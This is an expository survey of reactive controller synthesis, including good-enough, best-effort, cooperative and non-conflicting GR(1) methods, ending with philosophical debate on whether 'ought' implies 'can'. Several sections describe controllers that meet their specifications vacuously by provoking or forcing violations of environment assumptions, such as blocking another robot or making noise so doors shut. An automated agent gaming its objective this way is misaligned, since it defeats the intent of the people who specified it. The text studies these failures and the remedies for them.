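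$$\max(1-A,\,G), \qquad 1-(A-G), \qquad G/A.$$

These are numerical versions of the conditional, regret and ratio readings. The paper mentions a cleaning robot, with the robot's movements as outputs and the state of the doors as inputs. Suppose a building has 10 rooms, 6 of them are open, and the robot cleans 3. Then $A = 0.6$ and $G = 0.3$. The table shows the robot's scores and how they change if it cleans another room, or if somebody shuts the doors of open rooms it hasn't cleaned.

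| Case | $A$ | $G$ | $\max(1-A, G)$ | $1-(A-G)$ | $G/A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 open, 3 cleaned | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| One more room cleaned | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| One uncleaned room shut instead | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Three uncleaned rooms shut | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

When three doors shut, all three scores rise, and two of them become perfect, although the robot has done no more cleaning.

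The functions differ in how much credit they give for shutting a door compared with cleaning a room. Under the implication, $\max(1-A, G)$, the original score of 0.4 comes entirely from the four rooms that were already shut, so cleaning a fourth room adds nothing, but shutting another adds 0.1. Under the difference, both add 0.1. Under the ratio, cleaning adds more until only one open room is left to clean, when either cleaning it or shutting its door brings the score to 1.

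Almagor and Kupferman recommend the implication for harsh environments. Their example is a server that suffers so many power failures that it does better to stay off than to keep reconnecting. They also suggest reducing the credit for hopelessness by multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the robot's score is $\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(1-A),\, G\big)$. It starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.4 if the robot cleans a fourth room, but only to 0.35 if three doors shut.

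### Doors that shut because of the robot

In this formalism, it doesn't matter why a door shut. Suppose the robot keeps banging into walls, and the people in nearby rooms shut their doors because of the noise. To find $A$, we hold the input sequence fixed and vary the outputs, so we compare the noisy robot with a quiet robot whose doors shut at the same moments. The quiet robot could not have cleaned those rooms either, so the noisy robot's failure to clean them doesn't count against it. The noisy robot is good enough as long as it would clean every room that stayed open, even if its noise causes every door to shut.

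Hunter and colleagues argue that it is natural to model disturbances to a system as a fixed sequence of events if they don't depend on the system's behaviour. This suits gusts of wind, but not people operating doors, who may respond to what the system does.

The worst-case version of good-enough synthesis doesn't penalize the robot for shut doors, but it doesn't reward the robot for them either. A controller's value is its lowest score over all input sequences, including those in which the doors stay open however much noise the robot makes. Provoking people into shutting doors can't improve that lowest score, so this version gives no reason to prefer a noisy robot or to avoid one.

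Almagor and Kupferman also consider maximising the expected combined score, given a probability distribution over inputs. Because their model lets the probability of each input depend on the controller's earlier outputs, a controller can raise its score by provoking inputs that limit what it could have achieved. Suppose the robot can't tell which doors will stay open, and manages three rooms whatever it does. If it is quiet, six rooms stay open and it scores 0.7 under the difference. If it is noisy, people shut three of the other rooms at the start and it scores 1. An algorithm that maximises the expected score will choose the noisy robot.

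Another of their measures averages the plain score over only the input sequences where $A$ reaches a threshold. This could reward a robot for making noise on difficult days, because if the noise causes enough doors to be shut, $A$ falls below the threshold and those days drop out of the average.

Almagor and Kupferman remark that a controller that is good enough for a yes-or-no specification is also as likely as possible to satisfy it, since it succeeds on every input sequence that allows success. This is true if the controller can't affect the inputs. If it can, a different controller may succeed more often by making such sequences more likely. For example, if the goal is to clean a room and noise makes people shut the door, a noisy robot and a quiet one can both be good enough, but the quiet one will clean the room more often.

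### Comparing policies by how the environment would react

Best-effort synthesis holds fixed the way the environment reacts, rather than its inputs. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, define an environment strategy as a rule that specifies the next input for every history of the agent's outputs. An occupant who shuts the door when she hears a noise, and otherwise leaves it open, follows one such rule. Best-effort synthesis applies the dominance reading to these strategies. The set $\Gamma$ contains the environment strategies that the engineer considers possible. One policy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every strategy in $\Gamma$ that the other does, and against at least one more. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it.

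Such a policy always exists, but this needs proof because there are infinitely many policies, and each might have been dominated by a better one. De Giacomo and colleagues prove it with a construction based on the values described earlier: winning, pending and losing. They start with any policy and look for a history from which some other policy would have a higher value. From that history onwards, they switch to the other policy. They repeat this for histories that they have not yet dealt with. Since there are only three values, some policy attains the best value available at each history. The policy on which these changes converge attains it at every history it can reach, so no policy strictly dominates it.

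A good-enough controller must do at least as well as any alternative on every input sequence, which is a stricter requirement than not being beaten. Such a controller may not exist. For example, when each output has to match the next input, no controller is good enough, but every controller is best-effort because the environment might happen to match its guesses. Best effort can therefore be very lenient. In the request-and-grant example, a controller that ignores the requests and issues a grant at every second step is best-effort, since users might happen to make their requests at the right moments. Good-enough synthesis rejects that controller because it fails if all the requests come at the other steps.

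De Giacomo and colleagues compute a best-effort policy for a planning domain by solving two games:

1. They turn the goal into an automaton that tracks progress towards it, and combine this with the domain.
2. They find every position from which the agent can guarantee success, along with a policy that does so.
3. They find every position from which the agent can succeed if the environment cooperates, along with a policy for that.
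4. They have the agent follow the guaranteed policy where there is one, the cooperative policy where success is only possible, and any permitted action elsewhere.

Aminof and colleagues handle the more general case, where the engineer describes the environment with an LTL assumption and $\Gamma$ contains only the environment strategies that guarantee it. They solve another game to find the positions from which the environment can still guarantee the assumption, and they restrict the cooperative game accordingly. They prove that the whole problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. The best bound they could derive from earlier work was fourfold exponential. An engineer can therefore ask for a best-effort policy from the start and always get one, even when ordinary synthesis would return nothing.

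De Giacomo and colleagues show that, in planning domains, computing a best-effort policy is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal but only EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain. This is useful because goals tend to be short and domains large. In their experiments, computing a best-effort policy took only slightly longer than computing a policy that guarantees success.

Three papers from 2026 relax the all-or-nothing standard in another way, by dividing the task into several goals. *Multi-Property Synthesis* finds the most desirable set of goals that a controller can guarantee together, using a compact formula to represent the exponentially many combinations. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* lets the user give each goal a weight, and constructs controllers that try to achieve more when the environment is more helpful than it might have been. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* revises a controller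 when its user adds a goal, and suggests best-effort or good-enough controllers as an extension for when no controller can guarantee all the goals.

These methods rely on the user having several goals. If there is only one and the controller can't guarantee it, "the best set that can be guaranteed" is the empty set, which a controller can achieve by doing nothing. The controller that aims higher is an exception, because it must achieve the goal once the environment puts it within reach.

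### Which provocations best effort rules out

Best-effort synthesis compares reactions, but whether it rejects the noisy robot depends on which reactions the engineer considers possible. In a new example, the robot can approach a single room quietly or noisily, and the occupant then either leaves the door open or shuts it. She may be following any of four rules.

| Occupant's rule | Quiet robot | Noisy robot |
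|---|---|---|
| Always leave it open | cleans | cleans |
| Always shut it | fails | fails |
| Shut it only if there is noise | cleans | fails |
| Shut it only if there is no noise | fails | cleans |

Good-enough synthesis accepts both robots, because each cleans the room whenever the door is open. If the first three rules were the only possibilities, the quiet robot would strictly dominate the noisy one, and best-effort synthesis would reject the noisy robot. But the occupant might instead shut the door only if there is no noise. This possibility makes the two policies incomparable, so both count as best effort. Aminof and colleagues suggest settling such cases with an assumption about the environment, which sometimes works. If the engineer assumes that noise always makes the occupant shut the door, the only rules left are "always shut it" and "shut it only if there is noise". The quiet robot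 cleans the room under the second rule and the noisy robot never does, so best-effort synthesis rejects the noisy robot. Good-enough synthesis would still accept it, because the door is shut in the input sequence.

But no LTL assumption can express the milder and more plausible belief that noise never helps. An LTL assumption classifies each course of events as permitted or forbidden, and excludes an occupant only if her rule could lead to a forbidden one. The contrary occupant's rule can lead either to noise followed by an open door or to quiet followed by a shut one. An occupant who always leaves the door open can produce the first, and one who always shuts it can produce the second. Any assumption that allows for both of those ordinary occupants therefore allows for the contrary one too. "Noise never helps" compares what the same occupant would do in two situations, so it is a hyperproperty.

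In terms of the three values, best-effort synthesis rules out a provocation that turns guaranteed success into possible success, or possible success into certain failure, but not one that leaves success possible and makes it less likely. The courier who threw away her ferry money went unpunished for a similar reason.

If the engineer makes no assumptions, every good-enough controller is also a best-effort policy, so comparing reactions rules out none of them. If success can be guaranteed from a history the controller can reach, every continuation of the inputs is hopeful, and the controller succeeds on all of them. If success is only possible from that history, at least one continuation is hopeful, and the controller succeeds on that one. In both cases the controller attains the best available value.

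Probabilities can capture the milder belief. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that know only a range for the probability of each outcome. The standard approach is to choose a policy with the best expected result under the worst probabilities in the range, but many policies may tie. In one example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and both actions are worthless, so they tie. But the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$, so always choosing it strictly dominates every other policy. Abate and colleagues use dominance to break such ties, and prove that a policy that is both undominated and best in the worst case always exists and takes little more work to find than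 the standard method.

Their example also applies to the noisy robot. If noise halves the chance that the occupant leaves the door open, the quiet robot strictly dominates the noisy one, even if the engineer doesn't know what that chance is. The model rules out the contrary occupant because it links the results of the two actions.

This works only for actions available in the same state, because Abate and colleagues assume that the unknown probabilities in one state are independent of those in another. So it may not stop the courier from throwing away her ferry money, since riding to the bridge with the money and riding there without it start from different states.

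### Two processes that wait for each other

Treating inputs as given causes a worse problem when the inputs come from another controller built to the same standard. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, describe two processes that must each eventually send a message. Their standard, which is much like good-enough synthesis, allows a process to violate the specification on an input sequence only if no other strategy would have satisfied it on that sequence. A process that waits for the other's message before sending its own meets this standard, because if the other's message never arrives, the specification fails whatever the process does. But if both processes wait, neither ever sends a message, and the specification is violated even though each process meets the standard.

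Finkbeiner and Passing solve the problem by taking delay into account. Roughly, whenever a strategy takes a step that makes no progress, every alternative must eventually take such a step too. This keeps the processes from waiting indefinitely. Finkbeiner and Passing prove that, for many specifications, strategies that each meet this stricter standard also work together. But the result depends on the automaton that represents the specification, and some specifications that a controller could satisfy have no strategy that meets the stricter standard.

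Best-effort synthesis also accepts the waiting strategy at first, since the other process might send its message unprompted. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) considers agents that each do their best on the assumption that the others do too, and computes the largest collection of strategies that are best-effort under this assumption. This would eliminate waiting in the two-process example. A process that has received a message can guarantee success by replying, so any best-effort process will reply. Knowing this, the other process can guarantee success by sending its message without waiting, so a best-effort strategy must do so.

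### Where to put the assumption

Assumptions can therefore make best-effort synthesis much more demanding, but only if the engineer uses them to limit the environment's strategies. The traditional alternative is to replace the goal $\varphi$ with "if $E$, then $\varphi$", where $E$ is the assumption. An engineer can translate either problem into the other when looking for policies that guarantee success, as Aminof and colleagues explain, but the results can be completely different for best-effort policies.

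In their example, C-3PO, the *Star Wars* droid, has to load boxes onto a cargo ship. His captors will dismantle him if he stops loading while boxes remain, or if he hasn't finished when the ship has to leave. If he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. His goal is to avoid being dismantled before he is rescued. He can't guarantee this, because he doesn't control when the ship leaves or when Luke appears. If he assumes his captors follow these rules, every best-effort policy has him keep loading while boxes remain, unless the ship has to leave or he has already seen Luke.

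Now suppose C-3PO's goal is "if the captors keep to the rules, I survive until I am rescued", and he considers every possible captor. One captor starts with 40 kilograms of boxes, when C-3PO can load only 30 in one step. If he loads nothing, this captor leaves him alone, which breaks the rules, so the conditional goal is achieved. If he loads anything, the captor announces that the ship has to leave and has him dismantled, which the rules allow, so he fails. No policy that starts by loading can therefore dominate one that starts by doing nothing. So some policy that starts by doing nothing is undominated and counts as C-3PO's best effort, although it gets him dismantled whenever the captors keep to the rules.

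## Controllers that succeed by breaking their own assumptions

C-3PO achieved his conditional goal when a captor happened to break the rules. An agent that can make others break the rules doesn't have to rely on luck. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, imagine a coach who promises the team's owners a win, on the assumption that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can work hard at winning, or can injure one of the players in the last few minutes. Either way, the coach has kept the promise. (A footnote mentions two Italian football coaches who attacked their own players in 2012 and 2013, though most likely for other reasons.)

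A controller has the same opportunity whenever its specification has the form

$$\mathit{Ass} \rightarrow \mathit{Gua},$$

where $\mathit{Ass}$ is an assumption about the environment and $\mathit{Gua}$ is the guarantee that the controller must deliver. This is an ordinary condition on trajectories, and it doesn't mention the controller's options. But engineers usually add an assumption because no controller could deliver the guarantee without it, so "if the environment behaves as assumed" stands in for "if success is possible". A controller that can make the assumption false can therefore achieve vacuous success by reshaping its environment.

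### A controller that never grants anything

Bloem and colleagues give a small example with requests $r$ from the environment and grants $g$ from the controller:

$$\big(\Box\Diamond r \;\wedge\; \Box(r \rightarrow \bigcirc(\neg r \,\mathsf{W}\, g))\big) \;\rightarrow\; \Box(r \rightarrow \bigcirc g).$$

The expression $\neg r \,\mathsf{W}\, g$ means that no request occurs until there is a grant, and that if no grant ever comes, no request does either. The formula contains two assumptions: that the environment makes infinitely many requests, and that after each request it waits for a grant before making another request. The guarantee is that the controller issues a grant one step after every request.

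Now suppose the controller never grants anything.

1. If the environment never makes a request, it breaks the assumption that there will be infinitely many.
2. If it makes a request, it must then wait for a grant, which never comes.
3. If it waits forever, there are only finitely many requests. If it loses patience and makes another request, it breaks the assumption that it will wait.

Every trajectory breaks one of the assumptions, so the controller satisfies the specification by doing nothing. It didn't even need the assumptions. A controller that issues a grant at every step delivers the guarantee whatever the environment does, but the formula gives a synthesis algorithm no reason to prefer that controller to the silent one. (Good-enough synthesis for the guarantee alone would reject the silent controller, because success was always possible.)

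### Four demands

Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should meet four demands. It should be correct, delivering the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. It should not be lazy, so it should deliver as much of the guarantee as it can even when the assumption fails. It should never give up, so even if it can't enforce the guarantee, it should still try to achieve it in case the environment doesn't behave in the worst possible way. It should also cooperate, by allowing or helping the environment to satisfy the assumption.

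The plain implication only requires the controller to be correct. Suppose a flight control system has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a controller that satisfies the implication may stop serving planes altogether. When no controller can satisfy the implication, the synthesis algorithm returns nothing. The implication also doesn't require the controller to cooperate, as the silent controller shows.

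Bloem and colleagues express the differences as payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers within each row matters.

| Preferences | $\mathit{Ass}$ broken, $\mathit{Gua}$ missed | $\mathit{Ass}$ holds, $\mathit{Gua}$ missed | $\mathit{Ass}$ broken, $\mathit{Gua}$ met | $\mathit{Ass}$ holds, $\mathit{Gua}$ met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not lazy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
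| Cooperative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under the plain implication, the only failure is an honest defeat, so a coach who is about to lose can raise the payoff from 0 to 1 by injuring a player. Rewarding the guarantee more highly gives the coach a reason to win, but a coach who can no longer win still has a reason to injure someone. The cooperative payoffs remove that reason because an honest defeat is worth 0.25 and a defeat with an injured player is worth 0.

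### A stricter implication

One partial remedy comes from GR(1) synthesis. GR(1), or generalised reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted class of specifications that is popular in robotics. Apart from starting conditions, the assumptions and guarantees may contain only two kinds of requirement. Safety requirements are rules for each step, such as "never enter an occupied cell". Liveness requirements have the form "always eventually", such as "keep returning to the depot". A safety violation happens at a definite step, but nobody can ever observe a liveness violation, because the required event might still happen later.

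These restrictions make synthesis much faster. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) gives a time singly exponential in the number of propositions, compared with doubly exponential for full LTL.

GR(1) synthesis also uses a strict implication, under which the controller must not break a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. This rules out the silent controller, as Bloem and colleagues explain. One step after the first request, the silent controller has broken its guarantee, while an environment that is still waiting has broken no safety assumption.

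But the strict implication doesn't help if the controller in the example only has to grant each request eventually, which changes the guarantee to $\Box(r \rightarrow \Diamond g)$. A controller that never grants anything then no longer breaks its guarantee at any particular step. The environment must still either wait forever or make a forbidden request, so this controller satisfies the specification again.

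### A robot that corners its obstacle

Ehlers and colleagues show that GR(1) synthesis can produce this behaviour in a robot. The robot must patrol between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid without colliding with a moving obstacle, which may be a person or another robot. When the two are in adjacent cells, neither may move towards the other. Because they can block each other, the specification assumes that the obstacle will eventually move away if they stay adjacent for a long time.

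When the obstacle is in the lower left corner, the ordinary algorithm's controller sends the robot to trap it there, unless the robot is already very close to its goal. The trapped obstacle can't move away, so the assumption fails and the robot never has to reach its goal.

The same thing can happen at a door. An engineer might assume that the door always eventually opens, and also that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside. If the robot stands there forever, both assumptions can't hold. A real door would either stay shut or open onto the robot. Either way, one of the assumptions would be broken, so the robot would have no further obligations.

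The engineer could add an exception that lets the door stay shut while the robot is in the way. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that having to list them would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

### Keeping the assumption achievable

A more general approach restricts how the controller may affect the assumption. Bloem and colleagues describe two such restrictions, defined by D'Ippolito and colleagues. A best-effort controller (the term has a different meaning in best-effort synthesis) may force the assumption to fail only if no other controller that achieves the guarantee could have let it hold from the same history. The controller may therefore still force the assumption to fail when the guarantee requires it. An assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from satisfying the assumption.

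D'Ippolito and colleagues also propose that engineers check, before synthesis, whether the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. If it can, every controller the algorithm might produce is assumption-preserving. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The request-and-grant specification fails it because a silent controller would leave the environment unable to satisfy both assumptions, even though a controller that grants at every step would let it do so.

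*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, instead compares controllers by what they enforce and what they keep possible. Its example is an IT provider's contract. If the customer's computer breaks, the provider must eventually deliver a new one, or send a technician who repairs it and brings free printing supplies. The contract assumes that any traffic blockade eventually clears, and that a computer eventually works again if the technician can reach it and keeps working on it. But the provider can block the traffic itself. The following five behaviours all satisfy the contract.

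| Provider's behaviour | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Block the road and do nothing else | impossible once the computer breaks | impossible |
| Block the road, keep delivering supplies | always possible | impossible |
| Keep a technician at work and supplies coming | always possible | always possible |
| Block the road, keep delivering new computers | certain | impossible |
| Keep delivering new computers | certain | always possible |

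(Nothing in the model stops deliveries from getting through the blockade. The second behaviour keeps the guarantee possible because the computer might start working again by itself.)

The last behaviour is the best of the five. But neither the technician nor the blockade with new computers is better in every respect, because the customer would prefer the new computers and the other drivers would prefer the technician. The full hierarchy has 14 levels, and engineers have to decide how to rank the levels it leaves incomparable.

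The synthesis algorithm builds a controller for the highest achievable level, and the controller moves up a level if the environment's behaviour later allows it. The algorithm's worst-case complexity is the same as that of ordinary LTL synthesis. Ehlers and colleagues considered this too slow for robotics, so they looked for a faster method for GR(1) specifications.

### An extra level in the algorithm

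They identified two reasons why the ordinary GR(1) algorithm produces uncooperative controllers. It treats any position where the environment has no valid move as a win for the controller, and it may find such positions before it finds a route to the goal. It also doesn't distinguish between waiting for a door that may open and waiting for one that the robot is blocking. Their algorithm removes moves that would leave the environment without a valid reply. It also requires that, wherever the controller waits, some sequence of moves leads to progress, and that the environment can always reach each of its goals.

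Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) independently developed a similar solution in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, after every history it can produce, the environment can still satisfy its liveness assumptions. This is a hyperproperty rather than a trace property, because removing trajectories from an acceptable strategy can make it unacceptable. For example, removing those in which the environment satisfies its assumptions leaves a conflicting strategy. No rewording of the original implication can therefore express the requirement.

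Their change to the algorithm is easiest to follow with one liveness assumption and one liveness guarantee. Let $Q$ be the set of all states, $F_A$ the states that the environment must keep visiting, and $F_G$ the states that the controller must keep visiting. $\mathrm{Pre}(S)$ contains the states from which the controller can force the next state to be in $S$. The ordinary algorithm computes

$$\nu Z.\,\mu Y.\,\nu X.\;\; (F_G \cap \mathrm{Pre}(Z)) \,\cup\, \mathrm{Pre}(Y) \,\cup\, \big((Q \setminus F_A) \cap \mathrm{Pre}(X)\big).$$

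The symbol $\nu$ denotes a greatest fixed point, where the algorithm starts with every state and repeatedly removes those that fail the test until nothing changes. The symbol $\mu$ denotes a least fixed point, where it starts with no states and repeatedly adds those that pass. A state passes if the controller is at its goal and can carry on from there, if it can force progress towards the goal, or if it can wait while the environment stays outside $F_A$.

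The part about waiting creates the loophole. Because the algorithm starts with every state in $X$ and only removes those where the controller can't keep waiting, it retains states where the controller can keep the environment out of $F_A$ forever. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth, innermost fixed point, $\mu W$, and replace the last term with

$$(Q \setminus F_A) \,\cap\, \mathrm{Pre}^{\exists}(W) \,\cap\, \mathrm{Pre}\big(W \cup (X \setminus F_A)\big),$$

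where $\mathrm{Pre}^{\exists}(W)$ contains the states from which the next state may be in $W$. The algorithm builds up $W$ from nothing, so a waiting state can enter only if it may lead to a state that is already there. Every waiting state therefore has a finite path to progress, and the controller chooses moves that follow such a path.

If the controller can reach its goal again and again without the environment ever visiting $F_A$, a path to the controller's goal may still be no use to the environment. Majumdar and colleagues fix this by adding the assumption to the list of guarantees. This doesn't change the implication, since the controller has to deliver the guarantees only when the assumption holds, but it makes the algorithm also keep a path to $F_A$ open.

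The extra level doesn't increase the asymptotic running time. With $n$ states and $d$ alternating fixed points, the time grows roughly as $n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$, which is $n^2$ for both three and four levels. (This applies to algorithms that handle whole sets of states at once. For algorithms that work through the states one by one, the new method has a worse bound than the best ordinary one.)

### What cooperation costs in practice

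Majumdar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a maze where two robots have to patrol between different corners and can pass between the upper and lower rows only through the middle. The ordinary algorithm, run in a synthesis tool called slugs, produced a controller that makes its robot wait for the other robot to leave its corner, then park in that corner forever. If the other robot is slow to start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead.

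They also tried larger mazes and a version in which the other robot can move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled robot, which makes blocking impossible. The table shows how many states each controller has and how long the controller took to compute.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary | Non-conflicting | Ordinary, no blocking possible | Non-conflicting, no blocking possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
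| 3 × 2 | 10, under 1 s | 46, under 1 s | 35, under 1 s | 50, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34, under 1 s | 1,401, 8 s | 1,119, 1 s | 1,513, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64, 21 s | 5,799, 201 s | 3,926, 37 s | 6,000, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397, under 1 s | 14,259, 32 s | 4,938, 2 s | 15,465, 54 s |

Wherever blocking was possible, the ordinary algorithm produced a controller that blocked the other robot. The non-conflicting controllers took about ten times as long to compute. The controllers also differed in size, in large part because blocking is simpler than patrolling. In the 3 × 10 maze, the ordinary algorithm needed only 34 states for a controller that blocks, but 1,119 when it had to produce one that patrols. The size difference matters because engineers often want small controllers, and Bloem and colleagues warn that optimising for circuit size, for example, can exploit the freedom that the implication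 leaves.

Ehlers and colleagues measured a similar slowdown. On the 15-by-8 grid, synthesis took 0.8 seconds with the ordinary algorithm and 1.3 seconds with the cooperative one. On a 32-by-32 maze with about two million positions, the ordinary algorithm took 28 seconds and the cooperative one took 464.

### Prevention and discouragement

A non-conflicting strategy leaves the environment some way to satisfy the assumptions made about it, but the environment may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a controlled robot and another robot that must go back to recharge its battery before it can continue to its goal. The controlled robot may leave the other robot's way to the goal open while blocking its way back to the charger.

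*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes two further limitations, using the example of a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. Non-conflicting strategies, which the paper calls graceful, stop the robot from standing against a door forever. But if one door stays shut, the implication no longer requires the robot to clean anything. Existing methods for delivering as many guarantees as possible assume that an adversary controls the doors and might open them only when the robot is far away, then shut them as it approaches. Simply combining those methods with graceful strategies takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

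Krishna and colleagues instead compute a separate graceful strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening. With ten doors, there are 1,024 strategies, each of which takes the robot to as many rooms as possible through its set of doors. While the robot is running, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot chooses among the strategies at random, with probabilities that depend on those estimates. They prove that the robot almost surely settles on the right strategy if the environment is non-adversarial, and in their tests this took no more than a few hundred steps.

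An environment is non-adversarial if it meets two conditions. First, as long as the robot's strategy is graceful, the same doors must keep opening whatever the robot does. Second, for any fixed strategy, there must be a limit on how long each of these doors takes to reopen.

Requiring that the doors don't depend on the robot in effect fixes the standard before the robot acts. This requirement is reasonable for automatic doors, but not for the earlier robot whose noise makes people shut their doors. That robot's strategy is graceful, because people could still open the doors. If they don't, the monitors can detect that the doors stay shut but not that the noise is the reason, and the robot may settle for the rooms that are still open. Cooperative and non-conflicting synthesis would also accept this strategy, since they rule out strategies that make the assumption impossible to satisfy but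 not ones that make it unlikely to hold.

### When the environment really is an adversary

Someone might object that forcing the other side to break the rules is a legitimate way to win. A chess player checkmates by attacking the king so that every reply would be illegal, and nobody considers that cheating. Similarly, a player without a valid move loses a GR(1) game. Bloem and colleagues accept that an engineer might want the silent controller if the environment is purely adversarial.

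But most environments aren't opponents. The assumption often describes other parts of a larger system, and if one component forces another to violate its specification, the whole system may fail. It can also describe a person, such as the pilot in an example from *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*. A flight stabiliser adds small forces to the pilot's, and it can keep the flight smooth only if the pilot's inputs are well behaved. The stabiliser could satisfy its specification by adding forces that make those inputs erratic.

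Krishna and colleagues observe that engineers often model the environment as an adversary simply because they don't know how it will behave. That is a good reason to want a controller that copes with the worst case, but it doesn't justify a controller that causes the worst case. A non-conflicting strategy satisfies the same implication as an ordinary one, even against a hostile environment, so engineers lose no correctness by requiring it.

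The objection is stronger when no such strategy exists and the controller can satisfy the implication only by breaking its assumptions. For such positions, Ehlers and colleagues suggest computing both an ordinary controller and a cooperative one. The system starts with the ordinary controller and switches to the cooperative one as soon as it reaches a position from which cooperation is possible.

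## A promise-breaker who makes himself unable to keep his word

People may be able to escape their duties much as these controllers escape their specifications. If "ought" implies "can", a person who can't do something has no duty to do it. This makes duty conditional on ability, so someone who destroys their own ability seems to succeed vacuously, as the dead-end policy did.

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version of the principle in which an agent who has an obligation at a given time must also have, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity is a situation that lets the agent use them. A chess player may have the ability to beat someone who refuses to play, but not the opportunity. Finding something extremely hard doesn't make an agent unable to do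 it. Kleptomaniacs generally don't steal in full view of a police officer, so Vranas concludes that, strictly speaking, they can control the impulse.

### Control and luck

The usual reason for accepting the principle is that we should judge people only for what they control. If sharks would have stopped a swimmer from reaching a drowning man, it seems unfair to blame her for not saving him, and therefore wrong to say that she ought to have. Vranas mentions two other common arguments: that it is pointless to advise people to do what they can't, and that we usually stop saying someone ought to do something once we learn that they can't.

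Vranas doesn't think these arguments establish the principle, and offers a new one:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is one of the agent's potential actions.
3. An agent's potential actions are those that the agent has the ability and opportunity to perform.

Vranas admits that step 2 may be more controversial than the principle itself. Someone might think that a smoker who can't break her addiction still has a reason to quit, because quitting would be good for her. Vranas replies that, by the same reasoning, a person under nuclear attack has a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it.

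The idea that people answer only for what they control has well-known critics. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each published a paper called *Moral Luck* in 1976. Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, but if no child appears, only for a minor lapse. He controlled the same things in both cases. Williams describes a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, and the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed.

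If results matter in this way, control can't be the whole basis of moral judgement. Nor can results, because we would then have to blame the swimmer whom the sharks kept out of the water.

### An evening at the cinema

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested the principle that "ought" implies "can" with a broken promise in *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'* (1984). At noon, Adams promises to meet Brown at 6 p.m. At 5 p.m. he goes to see a film instead, at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer arrive on time. If the principle holds, it is no longer true at 5 p.m. that Adams ought to meet Brown at six, and he seems to have escaped his duty by making himself unable to fulfil it.

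Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this is the wrong result. If Adams rings from the cinema at six, Brown might naturally tell him, "You ought to be here by now," even though Brown knows that Adams can't be.

### If the duty survives

If Adams still ought to meet Brown, the principle is false as a claim about what "ought" means. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that "ought" implies "can" only conversationally, meaning that listeners infer "can" from the speaker's purpose rather than from the meaning of the words. If a friend tells Adams at three o'clock that he ought to meet Brown, she is advising him. Advising the impossible would be pointless, so he infers that she thinks he can get there. Brown is complaining, not advising, so his remark doesn't imply that Adams can get there.

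*‘Ought Implies Can’* criticizes *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'*, arguing that "can" fails two standard tests for conversational implications. Listeners should be able to work out such an implication from what the speaker says, and the speaker should be able to cancel it, as in "some of the guests have left, in fact all of them". It argues that listeners can't always work out "can" from "ought", and that speakers can't always cancel it, and perhaps never can.

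Vranas argues that Brown's remark is weak evidence that the duty survives. Brown could say the same thing at 6:01, when nobody thinks Adams still has a duty to arrive by six. If Adams apologised and asked what he should do now, Brown would tell him to come as soon as he could, not to come by six. Vranas therefore interprets remarks like Brown's as expressing blame or describing what would have been fitting.

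Both sides have to accept that unfulfilled duties end at some point. Vranas was five minutes late for an appointment in January 1984, and he no longer has a duty to be on time for it. They disagree about whether the duty ends when the agent becomes unable to fulfil it or only at the deadline.

Vranas supports the earlier time with the case of someone who has promised to return a rare book to a friend by 9 a.m. but has left it in a distant country. At 8:30 she can buy the only other copy, which her friend would be almost as happy to have. She clearly ought to buy it. If her original duty had survived, she would have one duty to give her friend the first copy and another to give her friend the second, which seems absurd. An opponent could reply that the second copy is a substitute for the first, so the two duties don't together require her to hand over both books. Vranas claims only to have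 shifted the burden of proof.

In *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (2016), Henne, Chituc, Sinnott-Armstrong and a colleague try to settle the question by asking ordinary speakers. They argue that if the meaning of "ought" included "can", competent speakers would reject "he can't, but he ought to", just as they would reject "Pat is not male, but she is a bachelor".

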